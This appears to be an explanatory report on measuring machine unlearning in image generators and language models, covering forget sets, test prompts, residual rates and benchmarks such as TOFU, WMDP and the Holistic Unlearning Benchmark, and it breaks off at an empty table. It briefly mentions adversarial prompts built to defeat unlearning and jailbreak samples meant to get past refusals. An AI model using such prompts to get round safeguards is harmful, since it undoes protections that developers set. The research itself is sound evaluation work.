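# Measuring whether a model has forgotten a concept: forget sets, triggering prompts and random subsets

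## What a test of forgetting consists of

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data or the ability to produce a chosen kind of output. Developers apply it to image generators that imitate artists or produce pornography, and to language models that have memorised private or copyrighted text. To check whether unlearning worked, testers usually give the model a set of inputs and count how often the unwanted content still appears. The result therefore depends, sometimes heavily, on which inputs they choose.

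### From deleting records to removing concepts

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. Rules such as Europe's "right to be forgotten" let people demand that a company delete their records, but deleting a record doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to this demand.

In that setting, the request comes with a list of examples, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Success can then be defined exactly by comparison with the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different models. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore define exact unlearning as equality of two distributions,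 meaning that unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Matching answers on a finite list of prompts, however long, does not meet this definition.

Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so testers often use indirect tests. A common one is membership inference, which guesses whether an example was in the training data from the model's behaviour on it, such as how confident its answer is. After successful unlearning, the test should classify the examples in the forget set as not in the training data.

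None of this applies neatly when the request names a concept. Suppose the request is to stop an image generator from painting like Van Gogh. Nobody has a list of the training images from which it learned the style. They obviously include his paintings, but probably also posters, book covers and amateur imitations, scattered among billions of other images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this problem from the older one because the model may have learned the concept from "a large and unknown subset of the training data".

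One could try to filter the data and retrain anyway. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, did this for explicit images in version 2.0, using 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through version 2.0 and the older version 1.4. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 produced 417. The filter had evidently missed part of the concept. So even someone with the money to retrain can't produce a reference model for a concept, because nobody knows which data to leave out. Testers instead require that the concept no longer appear in the output.

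Papers use the same vocabulary for three rather different tasks:

- Forgetting random examples. A researcher picks, say, a tenth of the training images by chance and wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. Work on image classifiers relies on this heavily, although the results can change a good deal from one random forget set to the next.
- Forgetting a class. Everything under one label has to go, such as all the photographs of parachutes, and the dataset's own labels supply the complete list.
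- Forgetting a concept. The request supplies a name or a description, and somebody has to make up the forget set.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model can respond to a thousand particular paintings as if it had never been trained on them and still generate images in their style.

### The main unlearning methods

Most methods minimise a weighted sum, which Xu and colleagues formulate as a removal loss on the target, the ordinary training loss on the retained data, and an optional penalty for distance from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in how they remove the target.

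- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the model's error on those examples goes up.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the answers in the forget set as rejected responses and lowers their probability relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as they become unlikely.
- SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model and works from each answer's average log-probability per token.
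- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes a language model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while holding its activations on other text near their original values.
- UNDIAL lowers the original model's scores for the tokens to be forgotten and trains the model to reproduce the lowered scores.
- Random relabelling gives the examples in the forget set wrong labels, chosen by chance, and trains the model on them.
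- SalUn applies random relabelling only to the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on the forget set and to match them on the retain set.
- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains an image generator to steer away from whatever the concept's name would normally add to the picture.

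### From a request to a reported rate

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) carried out the Van Gogh request on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven removal methods, including ESD.

With ESD the forget set is nothing but the artist's name. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of the picture is noise to take away. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs that copy twice on the same half-finished picture, once with the name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes. ESD then trains the model so that, when the prompt is the name, it predicts

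prediction without the name − η × (prediction with the name − prediction without the name)

where η sets the strength of the push. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such training steps. No painting by Van Gogh enters at any point, because the model generates its own training material.

To get test prompts for images in the artist's style, Moon and colleagues had a language model list fifteen kinds of content for the artist, combined up to three of these at random, and had the language model write prompts around each combination. This gave about 10,000 prompts, including one for a hillside with grazing sheep in Van Gogh's manner and one for a Paris street scene in his thick paint. The unlearned model then generated images from the prompts. To detect whether each image still showed the style, they used a vision-language model, which, like all such detectors, makes mistakes. It compared each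 image with three that the original model had generated from the same prompt.

The reported rate is the share of images in which the detector found Van Gogh. It was 67.9% for the original model and 2.9% after ESD. Two other methods did much worse. The rate was 24.2% after UCE, which rewrites certain weights in a single calculation so that the model treats the artist's name as different text. It was 30.0% after AC, which trains the model to respond to the target as it would to a substitute concept.

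### The forget set and the test prompts

The literature often calls both of these the forget set, and some benchmarks use one set for both purposes. In the Van Gogh case, however, one is a name used in training, and the other is ten thousand sentences that were not used in training.

Forget sets and test prompts also fail in different ways. If the forget set is too narrow, part of the concept stays in the model; Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget dataset can omit records that contributed to it. If the set is too broad, the removal damages neighbouring concepts. Bad test prompts don't change the model, but they make the measurement wrong. For example, the detector found Van Gogh's style in 67.9% of the original model's images. On prompts like those that produced the rest, an unlearned model could pass without having forgotten anything. A triggering prompt is one for which the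 original model usually shows the concept, and a test made of other prompts can't detect much of a removal.

The worst case is when the forget set and the test prompts omit the same kinds of prompt. For artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues recommend a variant of ESD that changes only the weights through which the prompt's words affect the image. They report that it erases Van Gogh's style specifically when the prompt mentions his name. They also tested it on five contemporary artists and art series, using prompts such as "Art by [artist]", and had thirteen people rate on a five-point scale how likely each image was to be the artist's own work. The average rating fell from 3.21 for the original model's imitations to 1.12. This is good evidence about prompts that name the artist, but very little evidence about prompts that describe the brushwork or give the title of a painting, because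 neither the forget set nor the test included such prompts.

A low rate on the test prompts is not enough, since a model that returned a black square every time would score zero. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that a model that has forgotten Van Gogh's style should respond to a prompt for a Van Gogh style picture of a man walking through wheat fields as if the prompt did not include the painter's name, with similar image quality. It should respond to unrelated prompts as it did before.

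Checking whether the model can still produce other concepts takes a separate set of prompts, and the results can change the ranking of methods. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) removed styles one at a time from an image generator and used a classifier to sort the images. The methods ESD and UCE removed styles about equally well, with 98.6% and 98.4% of images no longer classified as the target style. But when the prompt asked for another style, the ESD models produced it 81% of the time and the UCE models 60%. For prompts about objects, the figures were 94% and 48%.

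### What the residual rate measures

The residual rate is the probability that the unlearned model's output shows the target concept, taken over a stated distribution of prompts and over the model's own random sampling. In symbols:

R(D) = Pr[ g(p, ξ) shows the concept ], with p drawn from D and ξ from the sampler

Here g is the unlearned model, p is a prompt, D is the distribution of prompts, and ξ is the random noise from which the model starts. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) define a failure probability of the same form, but they sample numerical encodings of text near the concept instead of prompts.

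The residual rate R depends on both the choice of prompt and the randomness in generating each image. Suppose one model shows the style every time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, while another shows it one time in ten on every prompt. Both have a residual rate of 10%, but repeated tries on a single prompt would distinguish them. A test estimates R by generating images from a finite sample of prompts and using a detector in place of a perfect judge.

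The formula does not specify D, so the number has no meaning until D is named. For example, "ESD leaves 2.9% of Van Gogh" is a result for prompts that one language model wrote from one set of instructions. Moon and colleagues also ran the same models on other prompts for the same concepts, and the table gives the average results for each group of concepts. The other prompts were translations into five European languages or, for nudity, violence and disturbing content, an older public collection called I2P.

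| Concepts | Model | Benchmark's English prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten celebrities | Original | 62.8% | 68.6% (translated) |
| Ten celebrities | After AC | 2.2% | 12.8% (translated) |
| Ten artists' styles | Original | 63.8% | 43.8% (translated) |
| Ten artists' styles | After AC | 41.3% | 23.5% (translated) |
| Nudity, violence, disturbing content | Original | 64.7% | 33.9% (I2P) |
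| Nudity, violence, disturbing content | After UCE | 60.3% | 35.6% (I2P) |

AC seems to remove celebrities almost completely when the prompts are in English, but almost six times as much remains when they are translated. For artists' styles, the rate after AC is lower with translated prompts, but the original model's rate is lower too, so at least part of the drop comes from prompts that no longer trigger the style in any model. UCE seems to reduce the unwanted content slightly on one set of prompts and increase it slightly on the other.

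Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On UnlearnCanvas, UCE's 98.4% corresponds to a residual rate of 1.6%, averaged over styles. Moon and colleagues' average for UCE over ten artists is 36.3%. The two benchmarks use different prompts, detectors, styles and starting models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the prompts.

Van Gogh is still a standard target, and papers test his removal in different ways. *DuMo* (2025) reused 20 prompts per artist from the ESD work and measured how far the images had moved from the originals. *ActErase* (2026) used 50 prompts from ChatGPT that pair a painting's title with the artist's name. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) also used 50 prompts, and counted a removal as successful if Van Gogh was missing from a style classifier's top three predictions. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports an average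 score of 23.63, against 24.87 for a rival method. Lower is better, but the average doesn't show what share of the images still look like Van Gogh.

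## Writing prompts that should elicit a concept from an image generator

Test prompts for an image generator should cover the many ways people might ask for the concept, and they should have reliably produced the concept before unlearning. These goals conflict. A stock phrase that contains the concept's name usually produces the concept reliably but covers few of the ways people might ask for it. Loose descriptions tend to cover more of them but produce the concept less reliably.

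### Fixed templates and users' own prompts

The easiest method is to write one sentence with blanks and fill them in. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark uses the template "An image of [object] in [style] style" with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. This gives 20 prompts for each style, such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". Zhang and colleagues tested 50 of the styles and kept the other 10 for later work.

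The original model almost always responds to this template as intended, because Zhang and colleagues trained it to do so. They collected 20 photographs of each kind of object, used a commercial photo-editing service to redo every photograph in every style, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the results, with captions that all followed the template. They then generated five images for each pairing of style and object from several saved versions of the model, and kept the version whose images a classifier recognised best. The classifier put 98% of the images from a model trained this way in the right style, compared with only 57% for a model trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. So if a style disappears from the UnlearnCanvas model's images after unlearning, the unlearning is almost certainly the reason.

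The model was trained on the styles using the same kind of sentence that is later used to test it, which is also a weakness, because the result is evidence of little beyond how the model responds to that kind of sentence. The styles are also more like photo filters than like a painter's work, which appears across the web with all sorts of captions. Breaking the link between one phrase and one filter is probably easier than removing Van Gogh from an ordinary image generator.

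Papers that introduce new methods often test with very few prompts too. By Moon and colleagues' count, the ESD and UCE papers each used one prompt per concept outside the category of unsafe content, and the largest number in the six method papers they compared was 50.

Prompts from real users avoid the artificial wording. The best-known set is I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts that Stable Diffusion users had shared online, sorted into seven categories of unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. Most of these prompts don't produce the content they are supposed to test for. Moon and colleagues point out that, in I2P's own documentation, one detector classed only 37.2% of the resulting images as inappropriate, and a nudity detector gave only 2.8% of them a probability of nudity above one half. A test of nudity removal that used the whole set would therefore include few prompts that produced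 nudity even before the removal. Zhang and colleagues note that I2P also doesn't cover objects or painting styles. Users are unlikely to have shared thousands of prompts for a painter whom few of them ask for.

### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues tried to produce prompts as varied as those users write, without relying on users. Their benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the prompts. For unsafe content, they used a variant already modified not to refuse such requests.

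The language model followed the same steps for every concept as for Van Gogh. It listed fifteen attributes and wrote prompts for random combinations of up to three. For the character Pikachu, the combination of accessories, attire and expressions gave "Pikachu dressed in a medieval knight's armor, holding a sword." Fifteen attributes allow 15 + 105 + 455 = 575 combinations, so a total of 10,000 prompts would require about 17 per combination. The language model then translated 1,000 of the prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, which added 5,000.

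An optimisation program produced another 1,000 prompts designed to defeat unlearning, bringing the total to 16,000 per concept. The main results use only the 10,000 English prompts. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the concept, averaged over the concepts in each group. Four of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. SLD steers each image away from the concept during generation, without changing the model's weights. SA adapts techniques for teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. Receler trains a small add-on to the model, and MACE recalculates some weights and also trains small add-ons.

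| Model | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| After SLD | 1.2% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| After AC | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% |
| After ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% |
| After UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% |
| After SA | 0.2% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| After Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% |
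| After MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |

Every method removed celebrities well, but none removed unsafe content well. Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is hard to remove because so many words relate to it. The way the prompts refer to the concept probably matters too. Their sample prompts for celebrities all contain the person's name, whereas a sample prompt for violence describes a city under aerial bombardment without using the word "violence". So the results for unsafe content, unlike those for celebrities, partly reflect how well the methods handle indirect prompts.

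Receler removed the target concepts most thoroughly overall, but it could also damage other concepts. After it removed Pikachu, the model drew a banana in only one of ten images when the prompt was "a photo of banana", compared with eight of ten for the original model. UCE, which left far more of the target concepts in place, drew the banana in six of ten. Moon and colleagues ranked the seven methods on nine measures, including image quality and running time, and UCE had the best average rank even though it came sixth at removing the target.

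The prompts have weaknesses. The attributes are rather generic. The language model was told to list each artist's recurring subject matter and leave out techniques, but for Van Gogh it returned accessories, attire, posture, colours, textures and "style", with no sunflowers or cypresses. Seven of the fifteen items also appear in its list for the singer Ariana Grande. The 330,000 English prompts are too many for anyone to read, and some are wrong. One of the prompts for Édouard Manet's style describes Manet himself sitting at an outdoor café, so a model could follow it perfectly by producing a photograph of a bearded man, without imitating Manet's style. The most serious weakness is that the model was told to evoke each artist's style clearly, for example by mentioning the artist. Ten thousand such prompts refer to Van Gogh in nearly the same way, even though their scenes vary a great deal.

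### Prompts that never name the concept

A model that seems to have forgotten a concept can still produce it when the prompt leaves out the concept's name. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows a model producing an image in Van Gogh's style from the prompt "A painting of starry night." after a method called SPM was used to remove that style. This is only one image, but it is plausible that the title of a famous painting can elicit its style. In another example from the paper, an unmodified model drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe when the prompt mentioned a landmark of Paris without naming one.

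Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested this systematically on 206 concepts, made up of everyday objects, celebrities, artists' styles, company logos and unsafe content. They used five kinds of prompt:

- The concept's name in a template, such as "an image of cat". There is one of these per concept.
- The name with another word stuck to the front, such as "cutecat". There are ten.
- Synonyms and nicknames, such as "kitten". There are ten, but none for celebrities and artists.
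- A one-sentence description that avoids the name. There are five.
- A longer version of each description, which also makes five.

ChatGPT wrote the last three kinds. The long description of a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The one for Van Gogh mentions Arles, starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees and thick brushwork. Each prompt produced 30 images, and a classifier for each domain checked them for the concept.

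A model can't be faulted for failing to draw a concept from a description too vague for anyone to identify. *EMMA* tested for this by showing 94 descriptions, half short and half long, to four native English speakers, who chose the right concept for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They identified every object and logo, but only 80% of the artists. The test was fairly lenient, because each person chose from five options, two of them random, so guessing would give 20%, and recognising a concept on a list is easier than naming it unprompted.

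In Wei and colleagues' tests, erased objects appeared more often when the prompt described them than when it named them. After MACE, the object appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt contained its name, 23.6% with a short description and 29.5% with a long one. From the name to the long description, the rate rose from 10.3% to 38.3% for ESD and from 17.4% to 26.2% for UCE. MACE was therefore clearly the best of the three methods when the prompt contained the name, but UCE was the best with a long description.

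The likely reason is that these methods work on the name. MACE trained the model to treat the name of an object as "sky", and UCE replaced it with a broader word, such as "animal" for "cat". Neither replacement directly affects a prompt about a wagging tail. A company that only wants to stop casual requests for a celebrity by name may not care about roundabout descriptions. But then the claim should be that the model no longer responds to the name, which is weaker than saying it can no longer draw the concept.

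Synonyms are an intermediate case. After erasure with MACE, 9.5% of images still showed the object when the prompt used a synonym or nickname. "Kitten" is a narrower term than "cat" rather than a true synonym, and narrower terms raise a separate question.

### Broader terms, narrower terms and combinations

If the request is to remove vehicles, cars should presumably go as well. If the request is to remove red cars, then red buses and blue cars should stay. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark to test such cases. It has 79 everyday objects, sorted under 11 broader categories such as vehicles, furniture and animals. Every object goes into the template

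An image of a [size] [color] [material] [object]

where each attribute has three possible values and can also be left out. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Saha and colleagues generated four images from each.

By one of Saha and colleagues' detectors, the original model drew the object in about 93% of images. After unlearning with six different methods, between 23% and 34% of images for the forget set still showed it. The figure for MACE was 29%, compared with 1.4% in Wei and colleagues' test, which used the bare name and what appears to be the same list of objects. The extra adjectives in Saha and colleagues' prompts may well explain much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the detectors differ and Saha and colleagues also used broader and narrower targets, such as "vehicle" and "red car".

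The effect is stronger for broader terms. When Saha and colleagues removed a whole category, prompts for its members got around the removal more than 80% of the time in six of the categories. For example, a model that has "forgotten" vehicles will usually still draw a car. The methods also damaged concepts outside the target. The original model drew these correctly about 92% of the time, and the unlearned models only 53% to 67%.

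The benchmark's strength is that anyone can see what it covers, but filling in every combination mechanically produces prompts like "a small red rubber giraffe", which few people would type. A model's behaviour on these prompts may differ in either direction from its behaviour on ordinary requests.

Narrow targets are also difficult because removing them can damage related concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove single pairings, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the pairing in 91% of images, but the model then produced other objects in the same style only 5% of the time and the same object in other styles only 15% of the time. If they had tested only prompts for the pairing, ESD would have appeared to succeed.

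Templates only work with an existing hierarchy, and nobody has drawn one up for Star Wars. The tool autoeval-unlearning (Mahan, Yeats and colleagues, workshop paper in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision*, 2026) has a language model draw one up for any target. It follows *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group. The language model lists the target's broader categories, specific instances, parts or attributes, and close relatives, as well as things that tend to appear with it.

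For Star Wars, the instances included Yoda and the Millennium Falcon, and the relatives included Star Trek. The tool then divides the attributes into unique and shared ones. Darth Vader and lightsabers belong only to Star Wars, so a model that still draws them has kept part of the target. Robots and spaceships also appear elsewhere, so the model should still be able to draw them. To classify an attribute, the tool prompts the language model with up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attribute was created exclusively for the target, and counts it as unique if any answer is yes.

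This takes very little work and adapts to any concept that the language model has learned well, but the quality of the results varies a lot. For Mickey Mouse, the tool produced no synonyms, instances or unique attributes. It listed ears, gloves, a nose and a hat, all shared with other characters. These provide plenty of prompts for checking damage to other concepts, but the name itself is almost the only prompt for checking whether Mickey Mouse has been forgotten. The developers also expect problems with specialised targets such as medical terms.

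### Varied prompts in the forget set

The same criticism of single keywords applies to removing a concept. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a keyword is only "a narrow point estimate of the concept". People can also refer to Barack Obama as the first Black US president, and to a banana as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. They also added random noise to the numerical encoding of a prompt, and the model still generated the concept with high probability. So the concept occupies a region of the model's input space, and training on one point in it may leave the rest unchanged.

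Pham and colleagues' remedy is to vary the forget set. A standard method might train the model to respond to "Barack Obama" as it would to "a man". They add the same context to both prompts, such as waving or shaking hands with a woman, and train on many such pairs. For celebrities, this improved a GPT-based erasure score by roughly 50% over versions that used keywords alone. They also report less damage to unrelated concepts, plausibly because the paired contexts show the model what to keep.

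However, the remedy covers less than the argument does, because the added contexts change what Obama is doing but keep his name in every prompt. The training doesn't directly cover a description such as "the first Black US president". The gain is good evidence that variety in the forget set helps, but it doesn't show that adding scenes around a name is enough to cover descriptions without one.

Language models now write prompts for both the forget set and the tests, which makes the two easy to mix up. *TILDE* (2026) instructs a language model to write simple prompts of four to ten words in which the concept is clearly visible. For concepts the image generator should retain, the language model lists about 50 that are related to the target, leaving out its synonyms, subtypes and parts. It then writes ten scenes for each one the developers select.

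These instructions are reasonable for training data. But if a tester gives the same language model similar instructions for test prompts, the new prompts will probably resemble the ones used for unlearning, and the residual rate will look better than it would on prompts from elsewhere. When the autoeval-unlearning developers used their tool for both training and testing, they generated a separate list for each. That prevents outright copying, but two lists of what is unique to Star Wars will probably both contain Darth Vader. It would be safer to take the test prompts from another source, or to hold back a whole type of prompt from training, such as descriptions that don't name the concept.

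### Running the original model first

The tester has to run each prompt through the original model to find out whether it is a triggering prompt, because its wording alone isn't enough to tell. The tester should record how often the concept appears, preferably over several runs with different starting noise. The tester then runs the same prompts through the unlearned model and uses the same detector to judge both sets of images.

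Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, with one image for each. The original model shows the concept in 600 of the images, and the unlearned model shows it in 60. The residual rate over all prompts is 60/1,000, or 6%. But only 600 images showed the concept in the first place, so the share that remains is

residual rate after unlearning ÷ rate for the original model = 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10

or 10% of what was there. Now suppose that another tester uses vaguer prompts, only 20% of which trigger the original model. If the removal is equally effective on these, the residual rate will be 2%. The second report looks three times as good, although the model is the same.

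A tester could instead throw out the 400 prompts that didn't trigger the original model and test the unlearned model only on the other 600. This is fine if those 600 prompts trigger the original model every time. But suppose each of the 1,000 prompts triggers the original model 60% of the time and the unlearned model 6% of the time. Then the 600 prompts passed by chance, and the unlearned model will show the concept in about 36 of their 600 images. The tester will report that 6% remains, when the right answer is still 10%. Running the original model again on the selected prompts solves the problem, because it will show the concept in only about 360 images the second time, and 36/360 is 10%.

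Some benchmarks do parts of this check. Wei and colleagues dropped celebrities whom the original model couldn't draw reliably, but they checked people's names, not individual descriptions. Moon and colleagues instruct their detector for styles and characters to return "wrong" if none of the original model's three images shows the concept. Their published rates are still shares of all images, so readers need to compare them with the original model's rate. For example, UCE's rate for unsafe content is 60.3%, which is 93% of the original model's 64.7%.

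Wei and colleagues also scored the original model on every type of prompt, so the shares for MACE can be calculated. The table converts their scores into the percentage of images that show the concept.

| Concepts | Original, name | MACE, name | Share left | Original, long description | MACE, long description | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 1.4% | 1% | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38% |
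| Celebrities | 89.7% | 2.7% | 3% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Artists' styles | 67.8% | 3.6% | 5% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 63% |
| Logos | 42.7% | 10.2% | 24% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 66% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% | 18.6% | 35% | 39.4% | 34.5% | 88% |

The residual rates alone are misleading for artists' styles. They are low for both long descriptions (6.9%) and names (3.6%), but the original model's rate on the descriptions was only 10.9%, so MACE left nearly two-thirds of it. The shares are less certain when the original rate is low, partly because a few false alarms from the detector can then make up much of both the original and residual rates. Even so, the share left is much higher for descriptions than for names in all five groups.

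Celebrities are the extreme case. The four people in *EMMA*'s check picked the right celebrity for 93% of the short descriptions, but the original model drew the right face in only 4% of the images. *EMMA* had ChatGPT write the descriptions using distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact, and a career highlight may identify someone to a reader without giving an image generator much information about the face. On the benchmark's scale, where 100 means that the concept never appears, MACE scores 97.9 on these descriptions, and the original model, with nothing removed, scores 96.0.

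## Writing questions that show whether a language model knows a concept

As with image prompts, a tester can first run questions for a language model through the original model, but the results are harder to interpret. A model can pick the right multiple-choice answer by chance, and it can fail a question in one wording but answer it correctly in another. Benchmark developers have tried several ways to establish what the original model knew, with varying success.

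### Four benchmarks from 2024

Much of the later work builds on four benchmarks from 2024, called TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP.

*TOFU* (2024) avoids the problem by inventing the knowledge. GPT-4 received a few attributes, such as birthplace and gender, for each of 200 fictitious authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. These authors were not in any model's training data, so, as *ICCU* (2026) explains, the tester must first teach them to the model by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). The model must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which ranges from 2 authors (40 pairs) to 20 authors (400 pairs). *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the questions that check for damage to other knowledge: 400 about the other invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about the world in general.

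The tester therefore knows almost exactly what the model had learned before unlearning. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured an average probability of 0.99 for the correct answers at that stage. A reference model is also easy to make, because the tester only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the target authors. But the model learned each fact recently and from one source, much as the UnlearnCanvas model learned its styles from one template. Facts about real people, which appear in thousands of training documents, may be harder to remove. TOFU also uses the same question-answer pairs as the forget set and as test questions, so a model can score well by suppressing particular wordings.

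MUSE uses real text: the Harry Potter novels and a collection of news articles. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used the Harry Potter part and started with a model trained on the novels. After unlearning, they checked whether the model could recite passages, whether it could answer questions about the content, whether membership inference still detected the books, and whether other abilities survived. A reference model retrained without the books still scored 28.9 out of 100 on the questions, plausibly because it had learned about Harry Potter from other texts. The right score after unlearning is therefore about 29, and a model that scores zero has lost more than the novels taught it. The tester doesn't know which facts the model learned only from the novels.

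RWKU tests whether models can forget 200 real people, whom its developers chose by the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. *Dataset Card for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning Benchmark (RWKU)* lists 13,131 test questions: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts. RWKU supplies no training documents to forget, since nobody knows where a given model learned about, say, Donald Trump. The forget set is instead text that the model itself writes about the person.

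Here the tester has to measure what the model knew, which may not have been much. Kim and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model from 2023, on the first ten people. They scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. Before unlearning, the model scored only 0.52 on ordinary questions.

WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its expert-written questions, each with four options, serve as a proxy for that knowledge. The forget set is a separate collection of documents. To build it, WMDP's developers defined a threat model, chose subfields and kinds of knowledge, found good databases and selected the relevant texts, according to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

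In Xu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 71.1% of the biosecurity questions and 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

which makes k about 61% for biosecurity and 30% for cybersecurity. This is only a rough estimate, because a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer. Still, it suggests that most of the cybersecurity questions couldn't show forgetting in this model, because it didn't know the answers to begin with.

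Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *LUME* adds synthetic short novels and invented biographies that contain personal data. CLEAR (2025) extends TOFU with synthetic faces to test models that can read images. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) and *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) test whether models keep harmless knowledge that is close to the target. But researchers still use TOFU heavily. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) evaluates six unlearning methods on all three of TOFU's splits. Its adversarial and multilingual questions cover only the smallest split, which has 40 question-answer pairs about two invented people.

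### Forget sets written by a language model

Zhu and colleagues say that an expert-made forget set may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and every new target needs another one. They had GPT-4o-mini write a textbook instead. Starting from only the name of a field, it

- listed 10 subfields,
- wrote 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which made 800, and
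- wrote five short chapters on each bullet point, which made 4,000.

Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and used the 20,000 longest as the forget set. They tested the result with WMDP's questions.

With the unlearning method RMU on Mistral 7B, the textbook and the experts' documents each reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 67.5% to 30.9%. On Llama 3 8B, the experts' documents reduced it from 71.0% to 27.8%, but the textbook only reduced it to 49.2%. A simpler set of key facts listed by GPT-4o-mini left it at 71.2%.

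These comparisons seem to depend a lot on how researchers tune the unlearning method. Xu and colleagues also ran RMU with the textbook set on Llama 3 8B, and accuracy fell to 33.0%, compared with 28.4% for the experts' documents. That is a difference of 4.6 points, compared with 21 points in the other paper.

For Harry Potter, the textbook worked better as a forget set than the novels. After RMU with excerpts from the novels, Llama 3's score on multiple-choice questions about the books fell from 75.6% to 36.8%, but its score on a test of school mathematics also fell, from 75.3% to 20.6%. With the textbook, it scored 26.2% on Harry Potter and 73.3% on mathematics. One likely reason is that most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, so training a model to forget them damages much more than its knowledge of the plot.

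GPT-4o-mini may also know things that the target model doesn't, and vice versa. With BiForget, the method in *From Domains to Instances*, the target model writes its own forget set. The model lists characters or concepts from the field and writes about each one until further text adds almost no variety. BiForget then adds 1,000 samples from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, and another 1,000 from question-answer pairs that the model writes. It keeps a pair if the model gives even the pair's least likely words a fairly high probability, which is a sign of memorisation.

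The Harry Potter set was about half as long as the novels. With RMU on WMDP, BiForget did slightly better than the experts' documents on biosecurity (26.5% against 28.4%) and slightly worse on cybersecurity (28.6% against 26.3%). Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the model's low accuracy in cybersecurity. This makes sense, because a model that is often wrong about a field can't write a good account of it and will make some of it up.

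### Asking the model what it knows

Suppose a man discovers that a chatbot can reveal some of his personal details, and he asks the developer to remove them all. He can list facts about himself, but he can't see which of them the model has learned. Kim and colleagues, in their September 2026 study, divide the possible mismatch into two errors:

- *Under Unlearning* happens when the forget set leaves out things the model knows.
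- *Out-of-Knowledge Unlearning* happens when the forget set includes things the model never learned.

They produced both errors deliberately with TOFU. For each of 20 authors, they taught LLaMA-2-7B-Chat ten facts and held back another five. One forget set contained five of the ten taught facts about each author, and the other added the five held-back facts. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

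| Forget set | Known facts in the forget set | Known facts left out | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
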